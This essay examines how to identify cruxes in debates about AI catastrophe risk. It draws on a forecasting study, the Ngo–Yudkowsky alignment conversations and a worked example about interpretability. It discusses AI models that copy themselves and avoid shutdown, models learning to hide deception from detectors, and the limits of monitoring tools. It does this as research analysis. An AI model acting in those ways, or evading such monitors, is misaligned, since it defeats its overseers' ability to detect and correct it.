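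Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the call, both had to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

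The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that beliefs had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

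### The leading crux

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting both a ten-minute and a one-hour version, this was the best 2030 crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs.

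Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if it does | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are 22.7 points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A negative finding would narrow the gap to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap. They got this figure by applying a percentage from their logarithmic measure to a gap in points. Averaging the two outcomes directly gives about 1.0 points.

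Even this small reduction depends on a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding. By Yael's own probabilities, the gap should stay the same on average, while by Blake's it should shrink by 1.8 points. They agree on which direction the finding should move them but differ greatly on how far. Lewis had argued that many disputes are like this.

### Different cruxes for each side

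Lewis had also predicted that opponents would often have different cruxes. The table gives some of the most informative questions for each group, all for 2030. Each figure is a median percentage of maximum VOI.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers officially declare a war that lasts at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
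| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, since people they trusted would need a reason to move. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers, including Neel Nanda, changed their minds. An assistant that named the researchers' views as the crux of the debate would therefore be describing only the concerned side. Learning whether the researchers had changed their minds would probably also push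 the two groups further apart. Their estimates will most likely not halve, which would make the concerned participants slightly more worried and leave most sceptics where they were.

Individuals had better cruxes than their groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues took the best question for each person separately, the median was 5.3% of maximum VOI for the concerned participants and 9.5% for the sceptics. This suggests an assistant could do better by asking users what they already believe than by giving everyone the same list of cruxes. But these figures are probably too high, because picking the highest of dozens of rough estimates for each person tends to select ones that are too high by chance.

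The estimates were rough. The METR question scored 0.90% among the sceptics when they spent an hour on it, but a nearly identical version scored 0.05% when they spent ten minutes. With so few participants, the ranking of most of the questions could also be due to chance.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups disagreed. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other enough or did not understand each other's arguments. The hours they spent are evidence against this, as is a survey at the end in which each side summarised the other's arguments fairly well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's overview noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that human survival requires many things to go right.

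A second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did disagree about many of these events, but no single question accounted for more than about 5 to 10% of the disagreement.

The third explanation, that the two groups had different expectations about the longer term, had more support. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

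The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore be partly about when it will become dangerous.

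The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, including how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues saw signs of this throughout the project but did not test it directly.

### What the 2030 questions leave open

The results support Lewis on near-term cruxes. Motivated participants who had moderators and weeks of time did not find a single event by 2030 that would close much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues use an invented example to show that such an event is possible. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. Learning which happened would remove almost all of their disagreement.

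The debate may still have strong cruxes. The questions covered fewer than eight of the 77 years in dispute, and a sceptic who expects AI to become dangerous in the 22nd century has little reason to change their mind because of what happens by 2030. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

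The study also could not detect conjunctive cruxes, because it measured one question at a time and participants did not forecast what they would believe after a combination of events. For example, a finding by METR, an election swayed by an AI and a large AI-caused disaster might together persuade a sceptic, even if none of them would do so alone.

Some questions may have failed because of their wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the debate. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being shut down. The organisers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030, but the answer had no informational value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such papers would be easy to produce, and another said that everything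 depended on who judged them. The METR question addressed some of the same issues and was much more informative.

The only question with a later date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It was worth 8.9% of maximum VOI to the concerned group, over three times as much as their best 2030 question, but almost nothing to the median sceptic. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast would need AI that people could control, and others that AI that useful would also be dangerous. So a longer horizon can make a crux more informative without making it a double crux.

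The dates 2045 and 2450 suggest the better candidate for a long-term double crux, which is how soon AI will surpass people in every relevant respect. To test it, researchers would have to ask the sceptics what risk they would see if convinced of the earlier date, and the concerned participants what risk they would see if convinced of the later one. If their answers nearly matched, timing would account for most of the disagreement. If the sceptics still said 1%, the disagreement would have to come from something else, such as whether AI systems will develop goals that lead them to harm people.

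### Surprising events and poor cruxes

One of the 37 questions asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%.

Neither group would change its mind much if it happened, according to their own forecasts. The question's value of information was 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. An event can therefore be surprising and show impressive AI capabilities but still be a poor crux for a disagreement about whether AI will be catastrophic.

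The participants' real reactions could differ from the ones they predicted. During the project, the concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates substantially when governments began to pay attention to the risk. As the questions resolve, the institute could ask the same 22 people how each result affected their views and compare their answers with their 2023 forecasts.

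## When the cruxes themselves are disputed

The 22 participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues all worked from the same questions but disagreed about the answers. In many disagreements, people also reject each other's questions. They may dispute what a proposed crux means, what would count as evidence for it, whether it affects the conclusion, or whether its concepts make sense. An assistant that lists a contested crux as if everyone accepted it misreports at least one side.

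A series of written conversations that began in September 2021 shows all four problems. AI researcher Richard Ngo and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over several sessions in a chat channel about how hard it will be to align advanced AI. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated and kept looking for their cruxes, and MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited.

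Yudkowsky argued that once AGI exists, a few developers will have at best between three months and two years before many others can build one that destroys the world. He thinks someone has to use an early AGI to prevent this, and he calls doing so a pivotal act. His stand-in example is to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip AI runs on, though he says he does not plan to do this. He expects an AI capable of such an act to be lethal unless alignment research becomes far better. Ngo thought AIs might become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining bad at pursuing large goals over long periods, and that those AIs could help solve the alignment problem before more dangerous ones exist.

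### Four ways to dispute a crux

One crux in the made-up map of the interpretability debate is that models will not learn during training to hide deception from detectors. Researchers could agree about every experiment and still disagree about this claim, because they use "deception" differently. Suppose a model rewarded in training for pleasing people tells users that their weak essays are excellent. One researcher calls this deceptive because users end up believing something false. Another calls it deceptive only if the model internally represents the essays as weak and conceals this. If a detector misses the flattery, only the first researcher has to count that as a failure.

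Even a carefully worded crux can be ambiguous. The leading crux in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was whether METR or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown. A reader of the study's online summary asked whether a model could meet the shutdown condition by renting servers from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would be much harder than the rest of the test. Blake and Yael gave the finding different probabilities, which may be partly because they pictured different tests.

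The ambiguous word can also be in the conclusion, as "difficult" is in "alignment is difficult." In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains that he means difficult by a very low standard. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Nanda's standard is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and by that standard alignment could be very difficult even if Yudkowsky were far too pessimistic.

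Disputes over meaning are often the easiest to settle. In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discovered that Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event with a negligible chance. Yudkowsky was using it to mean a favourable event that his model did not predict, and he wanted people to prepare for one. Ngo then became much less sure how much they disagreed about how AIs would think.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had more trouble agreeing on evidence. In another session, they discussed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released the year before. Ngo proposed giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence a month with an economics textbook, then asking that person and GPT-3 the same questions, such as what happens to inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. His larger objection was that rearranging sentences about economics has no more to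 do with scientific talent than a calculator's arithmetic does. Ngo then imagined a successor that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do even that by paraphrasing arguments it had read, without being able to do science. Ngo did not find this unreasonable, but he noted that this view made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently.

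Ngo and Soares disagreed about which tests matter partly because they expected different things to happen between current AI and AGI. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo describes a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. If he is right, we can learn something about later models from experiments on each new one. Soares expected a phase shift instead, and thought Yudkowsky did too. In his view, the AI of the time relied on vast numbers of shallow patterns, and the real difficulties would begin when AIs could make deep, coherent plans. He put almost none of his effort into aligning the shallow systems. Someone who shares this view will find little reassurance in a deception detector that works on every existing model.

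Yudkowsky could name results that would astonish him, such as an AI that designed nanotechnology with thoughts too shallow to notice that humans exist. But he expected that the first AI able to do such engineering could also end the world, so nobody could safely wait for the result. He also declined to list the abilities he thought GPT-like systems lacked, because a correct list would help people build AGI, so a crux map cannot include that evidence.

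A crux can also be clear and testable but irrelevant to what one side believes. Ngo wrote that he expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general intelligence, and he thought Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ended. He was much more doubtful that an AI would design advanced nanomachinery by then, which he considered a different order of problem.

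An assistant that built its crux map from Ngo's document alone would treat an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence against Yudkowsky, although he wrote in 2021 that such a proof would fit his view. The date matters because the same reply after a proof would look like an excuse. *A central AI alignment problem* raises a similar objection to the whole field, arguing that nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, so success in current work would not make its author much more hopeful.

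The most stubborn dispute was about concepts. Both men used "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their predicted results, not the moral theory of that name. Ngo asked why an AI could not be non-consequentialist about which plans it produced, and Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for "nonwet water". Ngo was thinking about what happens inside the AI, which might describe a plan without trying to get anyone to carry it out. Yudkowsky held that any plan that works steers the world towards some outcome, and that the danger comes from the plan. Ngo therefore saw whether an AI can plan well without being a consequentialist as an open question, while Yudkowsky thought the idea contradicted itself.

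A narrower question worked better. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of an AI that solved only hypothetical problems was coherent, and that such an AI might be somewhat safer. He added that someone could make it dangerous simply by giving it the real world as its next problem.

### What a single crux map would get wrong

The table shows what happened to some of the cruxes that came up in the first two conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

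| Proposed crux | Who raised it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An AI could do alignment research without first becoming extremely dangerous | Ngo, as a crux for himself | Yudkowsky thought this would take a more dangerous AI than building nanomachines would |
| AIs could be much more intelligent than people but much less inclined to pursue goals | Ngo, who asked if it was a crux for Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky replaced it with a claim about whether hard problems require search |
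| AIs capable of a pivotal act will by default use their outputs to shape the future | Soares, as a crux for both | Ngo accepted it for some pivotal acts but not for most |
| AIs can have a small amount of the ability to plan for effects in the world | Ngo, as a premise | Yudkowsky doubted it was much of a crux, since he knew of no pivotal act that needed so little |
| Less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world | Yudkowsky, as a crux for himself | Ngo questioned the idea of a pivotal act but agreed to work with it for the time being |

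None of these is plainly a double crux. Suppose an assistant chose the second row and wrote that the debate depends on whether an AI can be highly intelligent without pursuing goals, with Ngo answering yes and Yudkowsky no. That would misreport Yudkowsky, who said that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could build almost any kind of mind. His claim was about what developers will build first, with methods like today's and little time.

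The assistant might also present consequentialism as Yudkowsky's central idea because he spent hours on it, though he asked readers in a preface not to do this. When Ngo's summary called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, Yudkowsky changed it to "a concept". He said he talked about it because other people kept getting stuck on it, and that he would have explained different things if someone like Yann LeCun had been leading the other side. An assistant looking for cruxes in a transcript can therefore mistake a point that one person doubted for the foundation of the other's view. Shah (2022) condensed Yudkowsky's side into a numbered argument for a newsletter. The argument is far easier to read than the transcripts, but a list of steps does not usually show which ones a speaker relies on most and which he discussed only because he was asked.

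An assistant can still map Yudkowsky's view despite his objections. The best evidence for a person's cruxes is what that person reports. Yudkowsky reported one, which is in the last row of the table, and the assistant could quote it.

### The regress

If people dispute a crux, the obvious next step is to look for the cruxes of that dispute. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) recommends a similar method for getting experts to explain their forecasts. The expert names a related question, estimates how each answer would affect the forecast, and keeps adding levels by asking "why do I think this?" In one example, an expert revises a forecast from 10% to 13% after thinking through a single related question.

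The trouble is that people can dispute the new cruxes as well. Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations moved roughly through these questions:

1. How hard is alignment?
2. Could a fairly safe AI do alignment research for us?
3. Can an AI be very intelligent without pursuing goals?
4. Is every good planner a consequentialist?
5. Is expected utility theory a reliable guide to how advanced AIs will think?
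6. What counts as evidence for a theory like that?

Expected utility theory holds that a consistent agent acts as if it gave each outcome a numerical value and weighed it by its probability. Ngo wanted examples of successful predictions made with it. Yudkowsky answered that it makes predictions so familiar that nobody credits the theory with them, such as that people will look for another way to make money when a new regulation takes one away. Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that testable predictions are the main protection against this. Soares suggested that they had reached a "meta-crux" about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. Ngo and Yudkowsky dropped the subject within minutes. At the end of the session Soares proposed continuing with longer written pieces, and Ngo agreed, though he was unsure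 what would resolve any strong disagreement that remained.

Each new crux is supposed to be easier to check than the last, but here most of the steps went the other way.

Even a finite regress can be useless, because cruxes usually matter less the further they are from the conclusion. For example, the researcher who gives interpretability a 30% chance has claim P as a crux, that detectors will work on successor models. Suppose P has its own crux, and that crux has another. Each of these two cruxes is 50% likely and changes the probability of the claim above it by 40 points.

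| Crux | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Difference | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim P | 54% | 14% | 40 points | 0.13 bits |
| A crux for P | 38% | 22% | 16 points | 0.022 bits |
| A crux for that crux | 33% | 27% | 6 points | 0.004 bits |

The differences multiply, so each level makes 40% as much difference as the one above it. A 40-point difference shrinks to 16 points, then about 6, then under 3. Meanwhile, the number of entries grows. If each crux had three cruxes of its own, the third level would have 27 entries.

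This suggests a stopping rule. An assistant should add a level only if the new crux meets three conditions: its two answers would put the reader at least five points apart on the ultimate question, it is easier to check than the crux above it, and both sides accept that it bears on that crux. If no new crux meets all three, the assistant should stop and mark the crux above as contested.

The rule would have stopped the list above at the third question, which is harder to check than the second. The assistant could then look for a different crux at the same level, and the conversations contain a promising one. Ngo asked for the hardest task that people could get an AI to do safely. Yudkowsky answered with one he thought they could not, making two strawberries that are identical down to the level of their cells. He expected that the first AI able to do this could also end the world, and Ngo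 called it a "pretty reasonable bar". Both men understood the question, though testing it would be disastrous if Yudkowsky is right.

The five-point threshold is arbitrary, and the percentages will be guesses. The calculation also assumes that a lower crux affects the conclusion only through the one directly above it. Tyre's example of the man on the moon shows how this can fail, since one unstated assumption can support many reasons at once. An assumption about what counts as evidence might do the same. An assistant should therefore add up a crux's effects across the whole map before deciding it is too small to include.

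### Fogelin on deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin thought some searches for common ground are bound to fail. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), he argued that people can settle a question by argument only if they already share many beliefs and ways of resolving disputes. Two people who disagree about the length of a table can settle the matter by measuring it, because they both trust the tape measure. Following Wittgenstein, Fogelin used the term "framework propositions" for the commitments that determine what a person will accept as a reason, and he called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between them.

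In a deep disagreement, both people may be well informed, open-minded and free of errors in logic, and still have nothing to appeal to that the other accepts. One of Fogelin's examples was abortion, where people can agree on the biological facts and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. He concluded that such disagreements can't be resolved rationally, although one side may still persuade the other by different means. If he is right, a regress of cruxes in a deep disagreement ends at a framework proposition, and further questions won't help resolve the disagreement.

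The strongest reply is probably Andrew Lugg's. He argued in 1986 that shared ground is often a result of argument rather than a precondition for it. People can look for neutral facts, work on a smaller part of the problem, or change their own commitments in response to criticism. Two people who have no common standard today may have one next year, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that a disagreement is deep and not merely unfinished. A defender of Fogelin could answer that changing someone's framework is persuasion, not reasoning. But frameworks are rarely all or nothing, and people can use the parts they share to examine the parts they don't. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that when neither side has the better reasons, both should suspend judgement, and that this is also a rational resolution. That may be correct, but it would not help a researcher decide what to work on.

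The conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky give some support to Fogelin. Yudkowsky doubted that he could convey his central insights by arguing for them. He thought people would need homework exercises, which he had not worked out how to write. He compared these people to students in a Richard Feynman story who had learned the theory of polarised light but did not realise that it applied to sunlight reflected off water. Ordinary argument can do little when one person believes the other must learn to see something before they can discuss it. The sceptics and concerned forecasters who differed over whether to trust long theoretical arguments may have been in a similar position.

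Yet both men changed their minds about other things. After Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology, Ngo became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring a sudden jump in what AI can do, though he also came to expect AGI later. Yudkowsky revised his view of how much international effort it would take to control AI chips after the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the most advanced ones depend on a single supply chain. These changes fit Lugg's account better. An assistant should not tell users that argument cannot resolve a disagreement only because nobody has found a test that both sides accept.

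### How the choice of cruxes favours a side

Whoever chooses the cruxes also chooses the vocabulary. To answer the question "Can an AI perform a pivotal act without killing everyone?", a reader first has to accept that survival depends on one drastic act by one developer. Ngo objected that this framing "builds in doom by default". He expected early AGI to produce wealth and scientific advances first, which would lead the world to take the technology much more seriously. His own examples of pivotal acts were monitoring AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together, and giving world leaders compelling evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic and the second would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered one of the worst abilities to try to align. A map built around how much governments could reduce the risk would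 have put Ngo's ideas at the centre.

People on both sides object to vocabulary. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds live to an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly, and calls the essay's wording disingenuous.

The choice of cruxes also determines who has to prove what, and when evidence is scarce, the side that has to produce it will usually appear to lose. Yudkowsky complained that he could spend the rest of his life refuting people who were merely ignorant of why alignment would fail. He asked where Ngo's knowledge, rather than his ignorance, implied that it would succeed. Ngo wanted Yudkowsky to show that expected utility theory had made successful predictions.

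A crux map can shift this burden without loaded words. The made-up map of the interpretability debate lists two claims that must both be true for interpretability to succeed. A reader who knows nothing about the subject might give each a 50% chance, treat them as independent, and conclude that success is 25% likely. Another assistant could write that interpretability will fail only if models learn to hide deception and developers also fail to notice that the detectors have stopped working. The same reader would then give failure a 25% chance and success 75%, though each map might look reasonable by itself.

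Some people will not appear on either map. Someone who believes companies should not build models that might deceive their overseers has no answer to whether interpretability will be a good enough defence against such models, because they reject the plan that makes the question important. A map built from the arguments of people who accept the question will leave this camp out, and so will a survey that allows only yes or no.

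### Four remedies and where they fail

An assistant could write one map for each camp. Molly argues that people often disagree because they think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to think about a subject. In one example, Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, so he sees questions about two different crises as nearly the same question, while Bernice sees them as separate and both essential. Molly suggests letting each of them have their own tree of questions and asking them to make forecasts on each other's. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely something is, how much it matters, or how it relates to everything else.

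Separate maps are the best answer to a dispute over concepts. Yudkowsky's could start with what a pivotal act would require, and Ngo's with which abilities training is likely to produce first. But a reader who gets two maps with no question in common may choose the more appealing one. The maps are also hard to write. After hours of conversation, Yudkowsky was still correcting Ngo's summaries of his views, and said he was not sure he could summarise Ngo's without producing a caricature. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* restates a model that its author learned mainly from Yudkowsky. The author expects to be good at explaining Yudkowsky's view well enough to be mistaken for him, a test known as an ideological Turing test, but says the essay describes only a nearby view. An assistant's map of Yudkowsky's view might be less accurate than that essay.

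Another option is to attribute each crux to someone who holds it. In his preface, Yudkowsky asked people to do this by changing "Eliezer's main reply is" to "Eliezer replied that", because the second reports what they observed and the first is a guess about what he thinks. Attribution suits disputes over whether a crux matters, since an assistant can write that theorem-proving was part of Ngo's case and that Yudkowsky denied it was part of his own.

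But attributed cruxes go out of date, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. During one session Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. Two months later he added that he should have written that this would not surprise him. Driverless taxis have since gone into commercial service, which makes the first version false but not the second. Attribution also favours people who argue in public, and a map with only famous names would leave out the many researchers who have never written down what would change their minds.

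A third approach is to keep one map but mark its contested cruxes and give the rival formulations. For the dispute over consequentialism, an assistant might write:

> The question of whether an AI can be a good planner without being dangerous is contested. Ngo asks whether training could produce an AI that describes excellent plans without trying to get people to carry them out, while Yudkowsky asks whether any plan powerful enough to save the world could be safe, whoever carries it out.

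Marking a crux as disputed and giving both formulations shows the reader that an experiment might answer Ngo's question and leave Yudkowsky's open. This works well for disputes over meaning, where each side can state its own test. It is less useful when both sides mean the same thing by a crux and disagree only about whether it matters, because there is no second formulation to give. Marks also become less useful if they are everywhere, and every row in the table of Ngo and Yudkowsky's cruxes would need one. A company that disliked a test could also exploit the marks by proposing a slightly different test to make a settled question look open. An assistant should therefore use the mark only when some possible finding would settle one formulation and not the other, and when the people who prefer each formulation can explain why the difference matters.

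Finally, the assistant could drop the cruxes and only describe the positions. This avoids inventing a structure that the disagreement doesn't have, and it lets the answer include people who reject the question. But the reader no longer learns what evidence would change anyone's mind, which is most of what makes a crux map useful.

Keeping a description both short and informative can also be hard. When someone asked for a brief summary of the session on expected utility, a commenter replied with several paragraphs of imagined dialogue and called the result "comically oversimplified". The person who asked found it helpful but still too long. The next attempt was a single sentence: the two men disagreed about how hard alignment is and were discussing possible reasons for the disagreement.

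## Writing a crux-based answer, with a worked example

The debate about interpretability suits a crux map better than most alignment questions, because people on several sides have published their reasons and researchers can test some of those reasons. To write the map, an assistant has to define the question, find out who holds which position, choose a few cruxes, and check the current evidence on each one.

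### The question and the positions

The question of whether interpretability will become a primary defence still needs a date and a test. This example uses the end of 2036 as the date. The test is whether, by then, leading developers rely on interpretability to decide that a model is safe when no other method can determine whether it is.

The word "interpretability" needs a definition too. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* restricts it to techniques that rely on people understanding a model's internal computation. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, doesn't count under this definition if people only use its outputs. A deception detector could therefore work perfectly without being a success for interpretability. The worked answer uses a wider definition, which includes any method that reads a model's internal activity.

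At least four published positions bear on the question. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the field had "a real chance of success". Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from autumn 2026, arguing that researchers can already understand most of the individual neurons in modern models.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is more cautious. In a companion to the post that announced its change of direction, the team writes that interpretability is good for qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. It wants to gather evidence about particular incidents, not to prove that a model is safe. In their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the attempt to explain models through their smallest parts has failed and that researchers should study higher-level patterns.

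### Choosing four cruxes

The earlier made-up map had two cruxes, here called transfer and hiding. Neither covers Cammarata's argument or the tools that Anthropic's team now favours, so the worked answer needs two more. The percentages below are an invented reader's estimates, and this reader currently gives interpretability a 20% chance.

| Crux | Chance of success if true | If false | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
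| Transfer: detectors built on one model keep working on its successors | 45% | 5% | 0.17 bits |
| Translation: tools can describe a model's unspoken thoughts accurately enough to act on | 41% | 11% | 0.08 bits |
| Hiding: models will not learn during training to hide deception from detectors | 35% | 10% | 0.07 bits |
| Legibility: researchers can understand most of a leading model part by part | 35% | 15% | 0.03 bits |

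Legibility has the lowest value because a tool might catch deception without fully explaining the model, and a full explanation might still be too slow to use. It still belongs on the map because it is the main reason for one of the positions.

### Evidence on translation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity and describes it in words. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the snapshot. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. The researchers measure success as

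FVE = 1 − *E*/*V*

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. *E* is the average squared error of the reconstructions, and *V* is the error from always guessing the average activity. A score of 1 is perfect. The tools scored 0.3 to 0.4 after some initial training on summaries and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped with real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In a separate test, the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and converted the edited description back into internal activity, the model changed its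 rhyme about half the time.

The tool also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In the earlier exercise with a planted flaw, Anthropic had given the auditing teams a sample of the training data.

But the descriptions include made-up details. For example, the tool might report that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. No one can check a description of an unspoken belief against the belief itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect tests. In one, the tool more often reported that the model suspected a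 test when the model was being tested.

A tool like this can be very useful and still fall short of a primary defence, because deception may be rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and that a tool catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% for about half of the alarms to be correct.

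The same tool would do much better in an investigation. If a model has already done something harmful, and there is an even chance that it meant to deceive, a positive result from the tool would be right 99% of the time. This supports Google DeepMind's preference for studying particular incidents.

### Evidence on legibility

For years many researchers believed that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If this is common, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study a network, for instance with the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic used to find concepts in Claude.

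Cammarata helped establish this view and now thinks it was a mistake. When he retrained an early image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. His team estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix jobs began with one and expanded it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

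One reason for caution is that interpretability methods can find meaning where there isn't any. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It points out that several popular methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Cammarata's 90% would therefore be more informative if it were compared with the figure the same procedure gives for an untrained copy of Qwen. His work on image models includes a partial check of this kind, because the original architecture still comes out messy when he retrains it.

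Another reason is that a readable neuron may not be a useful detector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. All of this work used models whose internals are public, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron results apply to those companies' unpublished designs. Cammarata also has a commercial interest, since he works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught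 Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### What Anthropic's update changes

Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026 bears directly on two of the four cruxes. Anthropic's team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, which counts against legibility. It has also found that translating internal activity into text is tractable, which counts in favour of translation. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

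The reader's percentages imply that she gave translation a 30% chance and legibility 25%. Suppose the update raises translation to 40% and lowers legibility to 15%. The first change alone would raise her estimate for interpretability from 20% to 23%, and the second alone would lower it to 18%. If the two effects are independent, she ends up at about 21%, so the update has changed her view of how interpretability might succeed much more than her view of whether it will.

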